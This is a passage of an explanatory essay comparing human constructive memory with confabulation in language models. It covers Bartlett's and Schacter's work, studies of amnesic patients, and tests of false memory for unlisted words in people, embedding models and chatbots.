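# Human constructive memory as an analogy for confabulation in language models

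## What the analogy claims and the terms it uses

Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people rebuild past events from stored fragments and general knowledge, and sometimes get them wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce detailed false statements. Several computer scientists and psychologists have compared the two kinds of error. Some writers go further and argue that memory errs because it is flexible, that language models err for the same reason, and that anyone who wants the flexibility has to accept the false statements.

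An error made by a patient with amnesia helps show why it is tempting to compare human memory with confabulation in language models. In an interview for *Extreme amnesia cases, AI, and our imagined futures* (Wilde, 2025), the Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter recalled testing the patient when he was a graduate student. He would tell the patient an obscure or made-up fact, such as that the comedian Bob Hope's father was a fireman, and ask about it a little later. The patient would answer "a fireman" but claim to have heard it on the radio, or from a friend a couple of years before. The patient denied that Schacter had ever mentioned it, although he had done so two minutes earlier. Psychologists call this source amnesia, which means remembering a fact but forgetting where it came from.

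Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, elicited a similar-looking error from LLaMA-2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They asked it to describe detritivores (animals that live on dead organic matter) and then to give a citation for the description. The model cited a paper that does not exist and summarized it. They call this source amnesia too, but the label fits loosely. The patient had lost track of a real conversation, which Schacter knew because he had been in the room. The model's description drew on regularities across a very large body of text, so there may have been no single source to lose track of. LLaMA-2 is also an old model, so the case illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how often current systems make it.

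### Remembering as reconstruction

Episodic memory is memory for particular events a person has lived through, such as a first day at a job. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or what people usually do at a restaurant. The patient who knew about Bob Hope's father but could not recall being told had kept something like semantic memory without episodic memory. In healthy people, the two depend heavily on each other. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*, a review of evidence from patients with degenerative brain disease, concludes that general concepts are an integral part of memories of one's own life. For example, someone who remembers a birthday dinner fills in much of it from knowing what usually happens at birthday dinners.

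The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett demonstrated this filling-in in his book *Remembering* (1932), which describes how people read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and retold it repeatedly over days, weeks, months and sometimes years. His readers found such stories hard to reproduce exactly even after studying the text several times. According to LibreTexts' *Autobiographical Memories*, he thought this was because the stories didn't match their expectations of how a story should go. Their changes tended to make the tale more familiar. The school notes in Save My Exams' *Bartlett's War of the Ghosts Study (AQA GCSE Psychology)* list typical ones: the ghosts soon dropped out, canoes became boats, paddling became rowing, and hunting seals became fishing. If the memory had only faded, details would have been lost without more familiar ones replacing them. Bartlett's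 readers were rebuilding the tale using what he called schemas, organised knowledge from their own culture. He thought literal recall was possible under special conditions, and later complained of being read as saying that accurate recall is impossible.

This is the origin of the constructive view of memory, according to which people remember an event by piecing it together at the time of recall. The view explains how errors like those Bartlett described arise, but not why human memory works this way.

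### The constructive episodic simulation hypothesis

In *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory*, Schacter and Addis (2007) proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis as an answer to that question. The hypothesis has two parts, and the analogy with language models depends on both.

The first half concerns what episodic memory is for. The future rarely repeats the past exactly, so preparing for it requires imagining events that have never happened. The hypothesis is that people do this by recombining pieces of different past experiences. Someone planning to ask a new boss for a raise might combine the boss's office, a past argument with a landlord, and the way a colleague once handled the same conversation. Remembering uses the same stored details and the same process for assembling them. Schacter described to Wilde a brain-scanning experiment he ran with Donna Rose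 Addis, then a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory. They gave people a keyword and asked them on some trials to remember a past experience, on others to imagine a future one, and on others to do a control task that involved neither. Similar brain regions became more active during remembering and imagining. Some patients with amnesia also have trouble imagining new events, as well as recalling old ones.

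The second half is the by-product claim, which is that a system that can take experiences apart and reassemble them can also reassemble them wrongly. A woman who had dinner with one friend in Rome and with another in Lisbon may later remember the second friend at the table in Rome, a false combination of real elements. The chapter *Memory and Imagination* (2020) claims that the same flexible recombination processes that help people simulate the future can produce such errors.

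Schacter (2021), in *On the evolution of a functional approach to memory*, states the claim more carefully than some of the people who repeat it. He writes of a "potential cost", and he separates several evolutionary explanations that the phrase "adaptive error" tends to run together. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection favoured because it helped its bearers reproduce, an exaptation is an older feature that has taken on a new function, and a spandrel is a side effect of something else. Schacter sorts memory's failings into seven "sins". He treats two of them, forgetting over time and intrusive memories such as those of trauma, as adaptations and the other five as exaptations or spandrels, though he grants that it is often hard to tell which explanation is right. The by-product claim covers only certain kinds of error, chiefly those in which people mix up elements of different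 experiences. The review *Time in mind* makes a stronger claim, that the primary function of episodic memory is to supply details for recombination rather than to keep a faithful record of the past. Someone can accept that recombination causes some errors without accepting this stronger claim.

Schacter describes a mouse study that shows what good evidence for a by-product looks like, a 2020 experiment by Lau and colleagues on which he collaborated. Brain cells that store a frightening event stay unusually excitable for about six hours. A second event within that window tends to recruit some of the same cells, which usefully links the two memories. In the experiment, mice learned to fear a tone that came with a shock. Three hours later they met a harmless light, and afterwards they froze at the light as well. Mice showed no such false fear when the gap between the shock and a harmless stimulus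 was 24 hours. Silencing the cells at three hours reduced the false fears, and activating them at 24 hours produced more. The error therefore rose and fell with the process that was supposed to cause it. The study does not test whether false memories in people are a by-product of imagination, but anyone who claims that an error is the by-product of something useful, in a brain or in a computer, should want this kind of evidence.

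### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a neural network (a large web of simple units with adjustable connections between them) computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(s_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j / T) over all tokens j. Here T is the "temperature", a setting that concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The network learns to compute the scores through training. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained on the podcast StarTalk (transcribed by The Singju Post) that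 the network tries to predict the next word in documents that people wrote, and an algorithm adjusts the connections so that the right word becomes more likely next time. Later rounds of training shift the probabilities further, but the model still writes by drawing tokens. The draw includes no check on whether the resulting text is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, when asked several times for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose the last letter had a probability of 0.7 for C and 0.3 for D (the figures are made up). About three answers in ten would then be false, but they would be as fluent as the correct ones.

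### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Most people call such output a hallucination. Berberette and colleagues show that the technical literature uses the word inconsistently. Some researchers use it for any false statement, and others use it for output that is unfaithful to a source text. The second group distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. A translation program that renders "a creek" as "a large creek" has produced an extrinsic hallucination, even if the creek was large.

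Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" on other grounds. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, as when a person with schizophrenia hears voices. They argue that language models have no sensory experiences, so the term wrongly places the error in perception and suggests a consciousness for which there is no evidence. They prefer "confabulation", which clinicians use for the false memories that patients with certain brain injuries or diseases report without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues concede that this word is less widely known and less evocative.

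Their case against "hallucination" is good, but their case for "confabulation" is weaker than they suggest. Their own table defines confabulation as the production of a false memory, and it is not obvious that a model that has lived through nothing has memories of the relevant sort to get wrong. They also base an anatomical analogy on the term. They liken a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and human oversight to the missing right hemisphere, because clinicians often see confabulation after damage to the right side of the brain. They offer no measurement of any model to support this analogy.

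The term "confabulation" has nevertheless become more common. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, calls it the better-calibrated borrowing and proposes to separate ordinary from delusional confabulation in models. An early blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), compares models with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients can invent elaborate explanations for what one half of their body is doing, and seem to believe them. The post calls the behaviour of models identical but attributes it to the training text, where questions are followed by facts that answer them, so a model that lacks the fact has learned to supply something plausible. If that is right, the behaviour comes at least partly from the training examples, and different examples might change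 it.

In the broad sense that suits the analogy, a model confabulation is a fluent, specific and false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. The sotorasib answers fit this definition, but a popular misconception that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time does not. The narrower definition is useful because the analogy with human memory is about causes, and false statements that look alike may have different causes.

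### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. In people, remembering and imagining share one constructive system.
2. Human memory errors are by-products of that system's flexibility.
3. A language model produces true statements, false statements and inventions by one process, and its errors resemble human ones.
4. The false statements of a language model come from the flexibility of that process.
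5. No one can therefore remove them without losing flexibility, and they are worth tolerating.

In a model, flexibility means generative flexibility, the ability to produce new, well-formed combinations of learned material, such as a sonnet about tax law or a plan for a trip nobody has taken.

The first two steps are the two halves of Schacter and Addis's hypothesis, stated without its qualifications. One could be true without the other. Remembering and imagining might share mechanisms even if most memory errors had another cause, such as poor attention during the event.

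Step 3 extends the argument from people to machines and makes two claims. The first, that one process produces both the true and the false sentences, is close to a description of how sampling works. The second, that the errors resemble human errors, is an observation about outputs, and similar outputs are weak evidence of similar causes. A child and a faulty calculator can both get a sum wrong by ten for different reasons. The human hypothesis also concerns episodic memory, the recombination of events that a person has lived through. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that language models lack episodic memory and places the similarity mainly in observable behaviour, in the filling of gaps and the search for coherence. What a model has learned from its training text looks more like semantic memory, if it resembles human memory at all.

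So step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. It needs evidence about language models, preferably from experiments like those Lau and colleagues ran on mice, which would change the flexibility and test whether the false statements change with it. The human comparison makes step 4 a reasonable guess until such evidence exists, but would not be needed to establish the step after that.

Step 5 needs much more support, because even if the generative process produces false statements, a system built around it need not assert them. In 1987 Schacter and David Sherry, a researcher who studied how birds remember where they have hidden food, argued that a mechanism specialised for one function is sometimes unable to serve another, which they called functional incompatibility. They proposed that animals evolved multiple memory systems for this reason. Engineers could similarly pair the generator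 with a separate store of facts or a checker. People have something like a checker, since they can often judge whether they saw a thing, heard about it or only imagined it. Calling false statements "worth tolerating" is also a value judgement, and it is easier to accept for a short story than for a drug dose, although some writers defend confabulation as valuable in its own right.

### Hinton, Marcus and Schacter

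Hinton is the best-known advocate of the resemblance in step 3. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, he said of AI systems that "the way they work is very like the way we work". He was talking about how to make such systems behave well by setting a good example, as one would for a child, and false statements did not come up. His remark on confabulation comes from a talk in Toronto. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, transcribes him in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* as saying that hallucinations or confabulations "are exactly what people do". Hinton's example was Marcus's own belief that language models have a limited understanding of language, which Hinton presented as a confabulation. The example works as a joke but gives the analogy little support.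 An opinion about neural networks, even a wrong one, is not a false memory, and if every plausible mistake counts as confabulation, then it is trivially true that people confabulate all the time.

Hinton gave a better illustration on StarTalk. There are 35 sheep and a captain on a boat; how old is the captain? Many children of ten or eleven answer 35, because it is the only number in the problem and a believable age. Hinton said language models can sometimes be led into similar mistakes. But in the same conversation, as The Singju Post records it, he said that a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections and only two or three billion seconds of life to learn from, while a big language model has around a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. He said the two are solving "slightly different problems", which he takes as one reason to suspect that the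 brain does not learn by the algorithm that trains the models.

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus denies that the likeness tells us anything about causes. He observes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Language models have no intentions or emotional states, and everything they produce, true or false, comes from the statistical reconstruction of likely words. He is right that human falsehoods have many causes, but the analogy concerns only misremembering, and the other causes don't show that misremembering works differently from a model's errors. His claim that models cannot check their own work is also too absolute. Hinton's StarTalk account includes models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and testing is needed to find out whether such reasoning catches false statements.

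Marcus accepts a surprising amount of the argument. He agrees that one process produces both the true and the false sentences. He also more or less agrees with step 4, writing, "The very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations." He thinks some errors would remain even with perfect training data. Others conclude from this that the errors are unavoidable, but Marcus concludes that the process must be replaced. He expects the field to do better with a differently structured AI in which facts are "first-class citizens". He and a defender of step 5 disagree over whether any other process could do the same work.

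Schacter, whose research supplies the first two steps, is cautious about the third. In June 2025, Wilde asked him whether systems like ChatGPT come close to memory as psychologists understand it. He replied that they operate "in a slightly different way than we are, I think". He said that some of their errors resemble human mistakes, and mentioned a study from his own group in which people and two versions of ChatGPT wrote about equally creative short stories from three unrelated words. He did not infer from either similarity that the underlying processes are the same. He told Wilde that researchers do not understand language models well enough to compare them in detail with human memory. As an example, he asked what criterion a model uses when it settles on an invented reference.

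## Amnesic patients who cannot imagine new events

The idea that remembering and imagining share one constructive system grew out of work with patients who had lost both abilities. The best known is K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) recounts that he could no longer recall any specific event from his past, and that he reported "blankness" when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future. He kept his general knowledge and still knew facts about his own life. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who discussed the case in 1985, suggested that people need to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

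K.C.'s case alone could not establish this, because his brain damage was widespread and the accident might have destroyed two separate systems. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, raise the same problem for a second patient, D.B., who had equally severe amnesia and also could not picture his own future. Nobody published a formal test of imagination in a third patient, H.M., but they pass on an anecdote about him. He became amnesic after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". At other times he offered something from the distant past, or nothing.

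### Ten scenes to imagine

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) ran a better test, using patients with smaller injuries and giving everyone the same task. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, they compared five amnesic men with ten healthy men, two for each patient, of similar age, education and IQ. The patients' damage seemed to be confined to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is important for memory of events.

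An interviewer read out a short cue and asked the participant to imagine the scene and describe it in as much detail as possible. Seven cues named ordinary settings: a beach, a museum, a pub, a port, a market, a forest and a castle. The other three were about the participant's own future: Christmas, the coming weekend and a meeting with a friend. Participants had to invent something rather than recount a memory. The interviewer could ask whether they saw anything else but could not mention any object the participant had not brought up.

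The researchers then split each description into statements and counted four kinds of detail, up to seven of each. The participants rated how strongly they felt present in the scene. They also ticked statements that fitted their experience, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images", which gave a score for spatial coherence. A scorer judged how vivid a picture each description evoked. The researchers combined these measures into an overall score for richness.

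| Measure | Patients (mean) | Controls (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Spatial references (up to 7) | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Objects, people and animals (up to 7) | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Sensory descriptions (up to 7) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Thoughts, emotions and actions (up to 7) | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Spatial coherence (−6 to +6) | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Scorer's judgement of quality (0 to 10) | 3.9 | 7.1 |
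| Sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients were much better at saying what was in a scene than where those things were. Mullally and Maguire quote one who was frustrated that "There is no scene in front of me here". Yet the patients rated their sense of being in the scene about as highly as the controls did, and found the task no harder.

To guard against the patients forgetting what they were doing, Hassabis and colleagues kept a reminder card on the desk and checked during the trials that each man remembered the task and his own description. The patients still knew what beaches and markets contain, since their general knowledge from before the illness was intact. One patient did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, sounds and smells that belonged to each scene. A general difficulty with storytelling is also unlikely, because Mullally and Maguire describe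 another research group's amnesic patients who told detailed stories about drawings in front of them.

The study was small, and the main scorer knew which participants were patients. A second scorer who did not know gave similar scores, but this is only slightly reassuring because they re-marked just two of the fifteen participants. The coherence result is less open to scorer bias, because it came from statements that the participants chose without knowing what the statements were for. According to Mullally and Maguire, researchers have since found the same lack of vividness and coherence in seven new patients.

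One of the five patients, P01, was severely amnesic but imagined the scenes as well as his controls did. His case is therefore very important for step 1, although removing him from the analysis did not change which differences were significant.

### Remembering and imagining in the scanner

Brain imaging lets researchers look for a shared system in healthy people. The keyword experiment that Schacter described to Wilde, which Addis and colleagues published in 2007, had two phases. Participants first saw a cue word and constructed a past or future event. Once they signalled that they had one in mind, they elaborated on it. *Time in mind* reports that the left hippocampus was active while people constructed either kind of event. *Shaping the Space*, a 2025 review of mental imagery, lists part of the right parietal lobe and visual areas towards the back of the brain among the other shared regions.

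Most of the differences appeared in the construction phase. Imagining a future event also engaged the right hippocampus and the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. The extra hippocampal activity may reflect putting together something new. The overlap was much greater during elaboration, particularly in regions that contribute to thinking about oneself and picturing surroundings.

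In a later experiment, also described in *Time in mind*, Addis and colleagues had people recombine details of their own experiences into imaginary events, some set in the future and some in the past. The front part of the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active for imagined events, whether people set them in the past or the future. The back part of the hippocampus and the visual cortex were more active for real memories. This changes how the earlier differences should be read, because activity in the network depended partly on whether an event was real or imagined, rather than on whether it was past or future. The network can be called "one system" only if that allows for some parts being more involved in remembering and others in imagining.

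Activity in the same region also need not reflect the same process. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) discusses a study in which people imagined future events in a scanner and then took a memory test on them. The hippocampus was more active while they imagined events they later remembered than events they forgot, even after the researchers controlled for how detailed the events were. Some of the activity during imagining may therefore come from storing the imagined event. A scan cannot show whether imagining would fail without the hippocampus, which is why researchers keep returning to evidence from patients.

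### Patients who imagine normally

In *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010) reported a very different result from that of Hassabis and colleagues. They asked five patients with hippocampal damage, and one with larger temporal-lobe damage, to recount episodes from the remote and recent past and to imagine plausible episodes in the near future. The patients did worse than controls at recounting the recent past, but as well as controls at recounting the remote past and imagining the future.

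People whose amnesia dates from early childhood can also imagine scenes well. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, asked Jon to imagine the ten scenes. Jon was born 14 weeks early and had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus. He could rarely give a detailed account of what he had done earlier in the day. Yet his scenes were spatially coherent, and he scored 42.8 for overall richness, well within the range of the controls. A patient of similar age and IQ whose damage dated from adulthood scored 20.3.

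A second such patient, H.C., performed differently on different tests. One research group had found her impaired when it gave her single words such as "coffee" and asked her to imagine events in her own future. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, asked her to imagine ten scenes, most of them cued by a full sentence, and she performed like the controls. Her future scenes still matched the controls' when they were scored by the other group's method, so scoring alone cannot explain the disagreement, but the cues might. "Imagine you are standing in front of a large circus tent" supplies a place and an object to start from, while "coffee" supplies much less. Hurley and colleagues also cite a study of 21 children with early hippocampal damage, who could construct fictitious scenes despite having trouble recalling recent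 events.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Maguire and her colleagues think Squire's patients were not amnesic enough. Mullally and Maguire call the patients' memory deficits mild and say their memory did not differ significantly from that of controls. Squire and colleagues did report poorer memory for the recent past, so the two sides disagree about how impaired the patients were. Squire, McDuff and Frascino (2011) had already responded to Maguire and Hassabis's objections to the result in *Reply to Maguire and Hassabis*. The severity of amnesia cannot be the full explanation, because P01 had almost no reliable memories of his own life but imagined scenes easily.

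Another explanation is that people may have more trouble imagining events the more of their past they have lost. Squire's patients could still recall their remote past, while Hassabis's had lost memories covering anything from ten years to a lifetime. This explanation would fit K.C., and it makes intuitive sense, since someone with no stored episodes has nothing to recombine. But it would weaken step 1, because imagination could draw on memories without being the same process as remembering. P01 is also a problem for this explanation.

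In *Scene Construction in Amnesia*, Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire (2012) scanned P01 and found that the surviving tissue on the right side of his hippocampus became more active when he constructed scenes. They suggest that enough of this tissue still worked to support imagining, though not remembering. That is plausible, but if patients who fail count as evidence that imagining depends on the hippocampus, and patients who succeed count as having some working hippocampus left, no patient with partial damage could count against the theory. Researchers could avoid this problem by predicting from a scan, before the test, which patients will succeed.

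Jon may have succeeded in another way. He said that picturing things "doesn't come automatically" and that he had worked on it for years. He begins with a starting point and then fills in the details. P01 said that a scene comes to him in an instant and that he can explore it. Hurley and colleagues propose that people with amnesia from childhood may build their descriptions from general knowledge without truly visualising a scene. If so, a good score on the ten scenes does not always indicate the ability the test was meant to measure.

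### Scenes instead of recombined episodes

Hassabis and Maguire concluded from the patients' fragmented descriptions that the hippocampus builds a coherent space in which the details of an event can be placed. On this theory, called scene construction, remembering a dinner, imagining next Christmas and planning a walk across town all need such a space, so damage to the hippocampus harms all three. *The Hippocampus*, a review that argues for rethinking what this structure does, notes that patients fail even on made-up scenes unrelated to their own past or future. An account based purely on mental time travel cannot easily explain that failure.

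Hassabis and Maguire's account rivals the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, or at least its emphasis. Schacter and Addis stress the flexible recombination of details, whereas Hassabis and Maguire stress the space that holds the details together. Mullally and Maguire argue that recombination does not explain why hippocampal patients get lost so easily, and report that such patients can vividly imagine single objects with no surroundings. In a separate experiment, reported in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014), Mullally and Maguire asked amnesic patients to work out how events could have gone differently. The patients could take a situation apart, add and recombine elements, and arrive at plausible alternatives about as well as controls. The tasks did not draw on events from the patients' own lives, but the results show that at least one kind of recombination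 survives hippocampal damage.

Some findings also count against the scene construction theory. The patients in *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* did as well as controls on four tests of mental imagery, though they later had trouble remembering the materials. In *Preserved capacity for scene construction and shifts in perspective after hippocampal lesions*, patients saw a scene of walls and towers from above, then judged as well as controls whether a view from the ground showed the same scene. Both studies had people manipulate something they had just seen, which may be easier than inventing a market from one sentence. Still, the theory has to explain why only inventing a scene would require the hippocampus.

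The dispute matters because the by-product claim traces certain memory errors to recombination, as when someone remembers the wrong friend at a dinner in Rome. If remembering and imagining mainly share the construction of a space, that shared process gives no particular reason to expect errors about who was there.

### How much the overlap can support

Other patients show that the overlap is incomplete. P01 could imagine without remembering. People with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes general knowledge, show something close to the reverse. *Time in mind* reports that they remember recent events relatively well but describe fragmented and implausible futures. Step 1 therefore holds in a modest form. Remembering and imagining share important components, but each also needs things the other does not. Andonovski (2022) gives another reason for modesty in *Episodic representation*, where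 he complains that advocates of "episodic simulation" have used the term for several different things, from imitating a process to imaginatively placing oneself in a situation. Such a broad term makes it easy to say that two abilities both involve simulation.

Even the strong form of step 1 would not establish step 2, since remembering could share every component with imagining and still go wrong for unrelated reasons. Hassabis and colleagues' experiment could not have settled this because it measured the richness of imagined scenes, not the number of false memories. To link memory errors to the shared components, researchers would need to show that people make more errors when they do more recombining of details from past experiences.

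This evidence has no direct counterpart in an ordinary language model. K.C. was informative because his accident destroyed one kind of memory and spared another. A language model has no separate store of lived events that an engineer could damage without affecting its general knowledge. Some chatbots do save notes about earlier conversations, but deleting them would leave the model just as able to describe a tropical beach, whereas most of Hassabis's patients had trouble imagining such scenes. The closest human case may be Jon, if Hurley and colleagues are right that people like him construct scenes from general knowledge. His scores were much like those of healthy people, who probably construct scenes differently.

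## False memories of unlisted words, in people and in language models

The argument also depends on evidence about memory errors. Psychologists can use a list of words to produce one kind of false memory on demand. James Deese described the effect in 1959, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995, and researchers now call the procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. A language model can take the test in almost the same form as a student, so it is a convenient way to check the claim in step 3 that models' errors resemble human ones.

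### The missing word

One of the task's lists reads: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. Every word suggests "sleep", but "sleep" is not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure.

In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott had students listen to lists of 12 such words and immediately write down what they remembered. The students wrote down the lure for 40% of the lists. In a second experiment, with more and longer lists, the figure rose to 55%. Students in this experiment recalled some lists immediately and did arithmetic after others. They then took a recognition test, judging whether single words were old (on a list they had heard) or new. For lists they had tried to recall, they called 79% of the listed words and 81% of the lures old. For lists followed by arithmetic, the figures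 were 65% and 72%. They called only 11% of ordinary words from unheard lists old, so they were not simply calling every word old. Many also said they remembered hearing the lure, about as often as they said this of listed words.

Bartlett's readers had struggled with an unfamiliar story, sometimes for months. These students heard simple English words and made the error within minutes.

There are two main explanations for why people remember an unlisted word such as "sleep". One is that people store the gist of a list separately from its exact words, and the exact words fade faster. "Sleep" fits the gist at least as well as any word on the list, so someone who relies on gist will accept it. The other explanation is based on associations between words. Hearing "bed" makes the idea of sleep slightly more active in memory, "tired" makes it more active still, and after 15 words it may be as active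 as a word the person heard. The person could still realise that they only thought of "sleep", so a false memory also requires a failure of source monitoring, which is the judgement of where a remembered item came from.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because a word that all the others call to mind is usually also a good summary of them. In a 2008 review, Charles Brainerd, Valerie Reyna and Stephen Ceci described studies in which young children made fewer of these errors than adults. Gist theorists say this is because children are worse at extracting the common meaning. But children also have fewer and weaker associations between words, which could also explain the result. Under both explanations, the error depends on knowledge that people had before they heard the list. A language model has plenty of such knowledge, so it would be reasonable to expect models to make the same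 error.

Neither explanation involves imagining the future. The task shows that useful knowledge of meanings can cause people to misremember. That is a weaker claim than the by-product claim, and experimenters have had to test separately whether flexible thinking produces these errors.

### Turning the lists into vectors

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, make the boldest claim about what the task shows. They used an embedding model, a neural network that converts text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and search systems use this to find relevant passages that share no words with a query. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b, it equals (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| and |b| are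 their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A made-up example shows how such a system could produce a false memory. Each word is a vector of two numbers, which represent how much the word has to do with sleeping and with household objects. The studied words are "bed", (4, 3), and "blanket", (12, 5). The lure "sleep" is (1, 0), and an unrelated word, "ladder", is (0, 1). The system compares each test word with the stored words and labels it old if the best match exceeds a threshold.

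| Test word | Best match among stored words | Similarity | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.82 | Threshold 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bed | bed | 1.00 | old | old | old |
| sleep | blanket | 12/13 = 0.92 | old | old | new |
| ladder | bed | 3/5 = 0.60 | old | new | new |

At 0.82 the system makes the same mistake as the students: it accepts "sleep" and rejects "ladder". At 0.95 the mistake disappears.

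Real embedding models use far more numbers, and the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings. Barman and colleagues used a model called BGE-large, which represents each text with 1,024 numbers, to encode all 24 of Roediger and McDermott's lists. They chose a threshold of 0.82 because the system accepted no unrelated words at that level. It accepted the lure for 14 of the 24 lists, a rate of 0.583. They compare this with a human rate of about 0.55 and stress that they adjusted nothing to get the match. "These results are not an analogy," they write. They argue that human memory and the embedding model fail for the same reason, since any system that stores items by meaning and retrieves them by closeness will confuse neighbours.

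### Is it more than an analogy?

The numerical match is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different kinds of test. The human figure of 55% comes from free recall, in which students had to produce the lure themselves. The embedding system took a recognition test, in which it accepted or rejected words that the researchers gave it. On recognition, Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 72% or 81% of the lures, so the gap is 14 or 23 percentage points instead of 3.

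The rate also depends on the threshold, which was set so that the system accepted no unrelated words. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention with no special theoretical standing, and the students themselves accepted 11% of unrelated words. A looser threshold might bring the system closer to people on both measures, but it would have to be chosen to fit the human data, so the claim that nothing had been adjusted would no longer be true.

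In a follow-up paper, *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) again report a rate of 0.583 for BGE-large, but at a threshold of 0.864. If they scored the words in the same way both times, the two figures agree only if no lure's score fell between the thresholds. A memory system built on a different embedding model, MiniLM, accepted 5 of the 24 lures (0.208) at a threshold of 0.82. The researchers attribute the difference to how tightly each model clusters related words and to how they set the thresholds. That explanation is sensible, but it means that a rate near 0.55 is specific to one model at one setting. They also say that their theory predicts that such errors will exist, but not how many there will be. If so, the closeness to the human rate is not evidence for the theory.

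Some lures can be proved unavoidable. Suppose a system scores each item against one fixed query by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adding the products, and accepts any item that scores above a threshold τ. Suppose also that every studied word clears the threshold by at least m, and that the lure's vector lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words' vectors. The score of that average is the weighted average of the studied words' scores, so it is at least τ + m. If the query vector has length 1, the lure must then score at least τ + m − δ. With τ = 0.82, m = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, for example, the lure scores at least 0.85 and is accepted. Raising the threshold enough to exclude it could also exclude some studied words.

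The proof is sound, but it assumes a single fixed query, such as a search for "everything to do with sleep". In a recognition test, each test word can act as its own query, and a studied word then matches its stored copy perfectly. This is why a threshold of 0.95 excluded "sleep" in the made-up example but kept "bed" and "blanket". Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met the conditions of the proof. If those conditions had held at the threshold in the experiment, all 24 would have been accepted, but only 14 were, so the proof seems to describe a different decision from the one they measured.

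A brain probably cannot avoid these errors in the same way, because a person does not encode a word identically each time they meet it. Overlapping representations may well contribute to human false memories. But Barman and colleagues did not measure any brains, and at one point in *The Geometry of Forgetting* they describe the human mechanism as "analogous". Their result is useful because it shows that similarity alone can produce this kind of error, though it does not establish that similarity causes it in people.

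It also leaves open what a chatbot would do. An embedding model turns text into numbers but doesn't write anything, so it can't confabulate in the sense that matters for the argument.

### Giving the lists to language models

Several groups have given the lists to models that generate text. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a small and a large model from each of three families. The opening message contained all the lists. Each later message in the conversation gave one word, and the model had to reply with one letter if the word had been on a list and another if it had not. The researchers used 30 versions of the prompt, with different wording and punctuation, because such small changes can alter a model's answers. They concluded that larger models are not susceptible to the human error.

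Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that models, like humans, are susceptible to false memories of related words. They followed Roediger and McDermott's design more closely. They told GPT-4 that it was a participant in a memory experiment, gave it 120 words from eight lists, and had it mark 48 test words as old or new. For each word it marked old, it also had to say whether it vividly remembered seeing it. In one condition, it did some arithmetic before the test.

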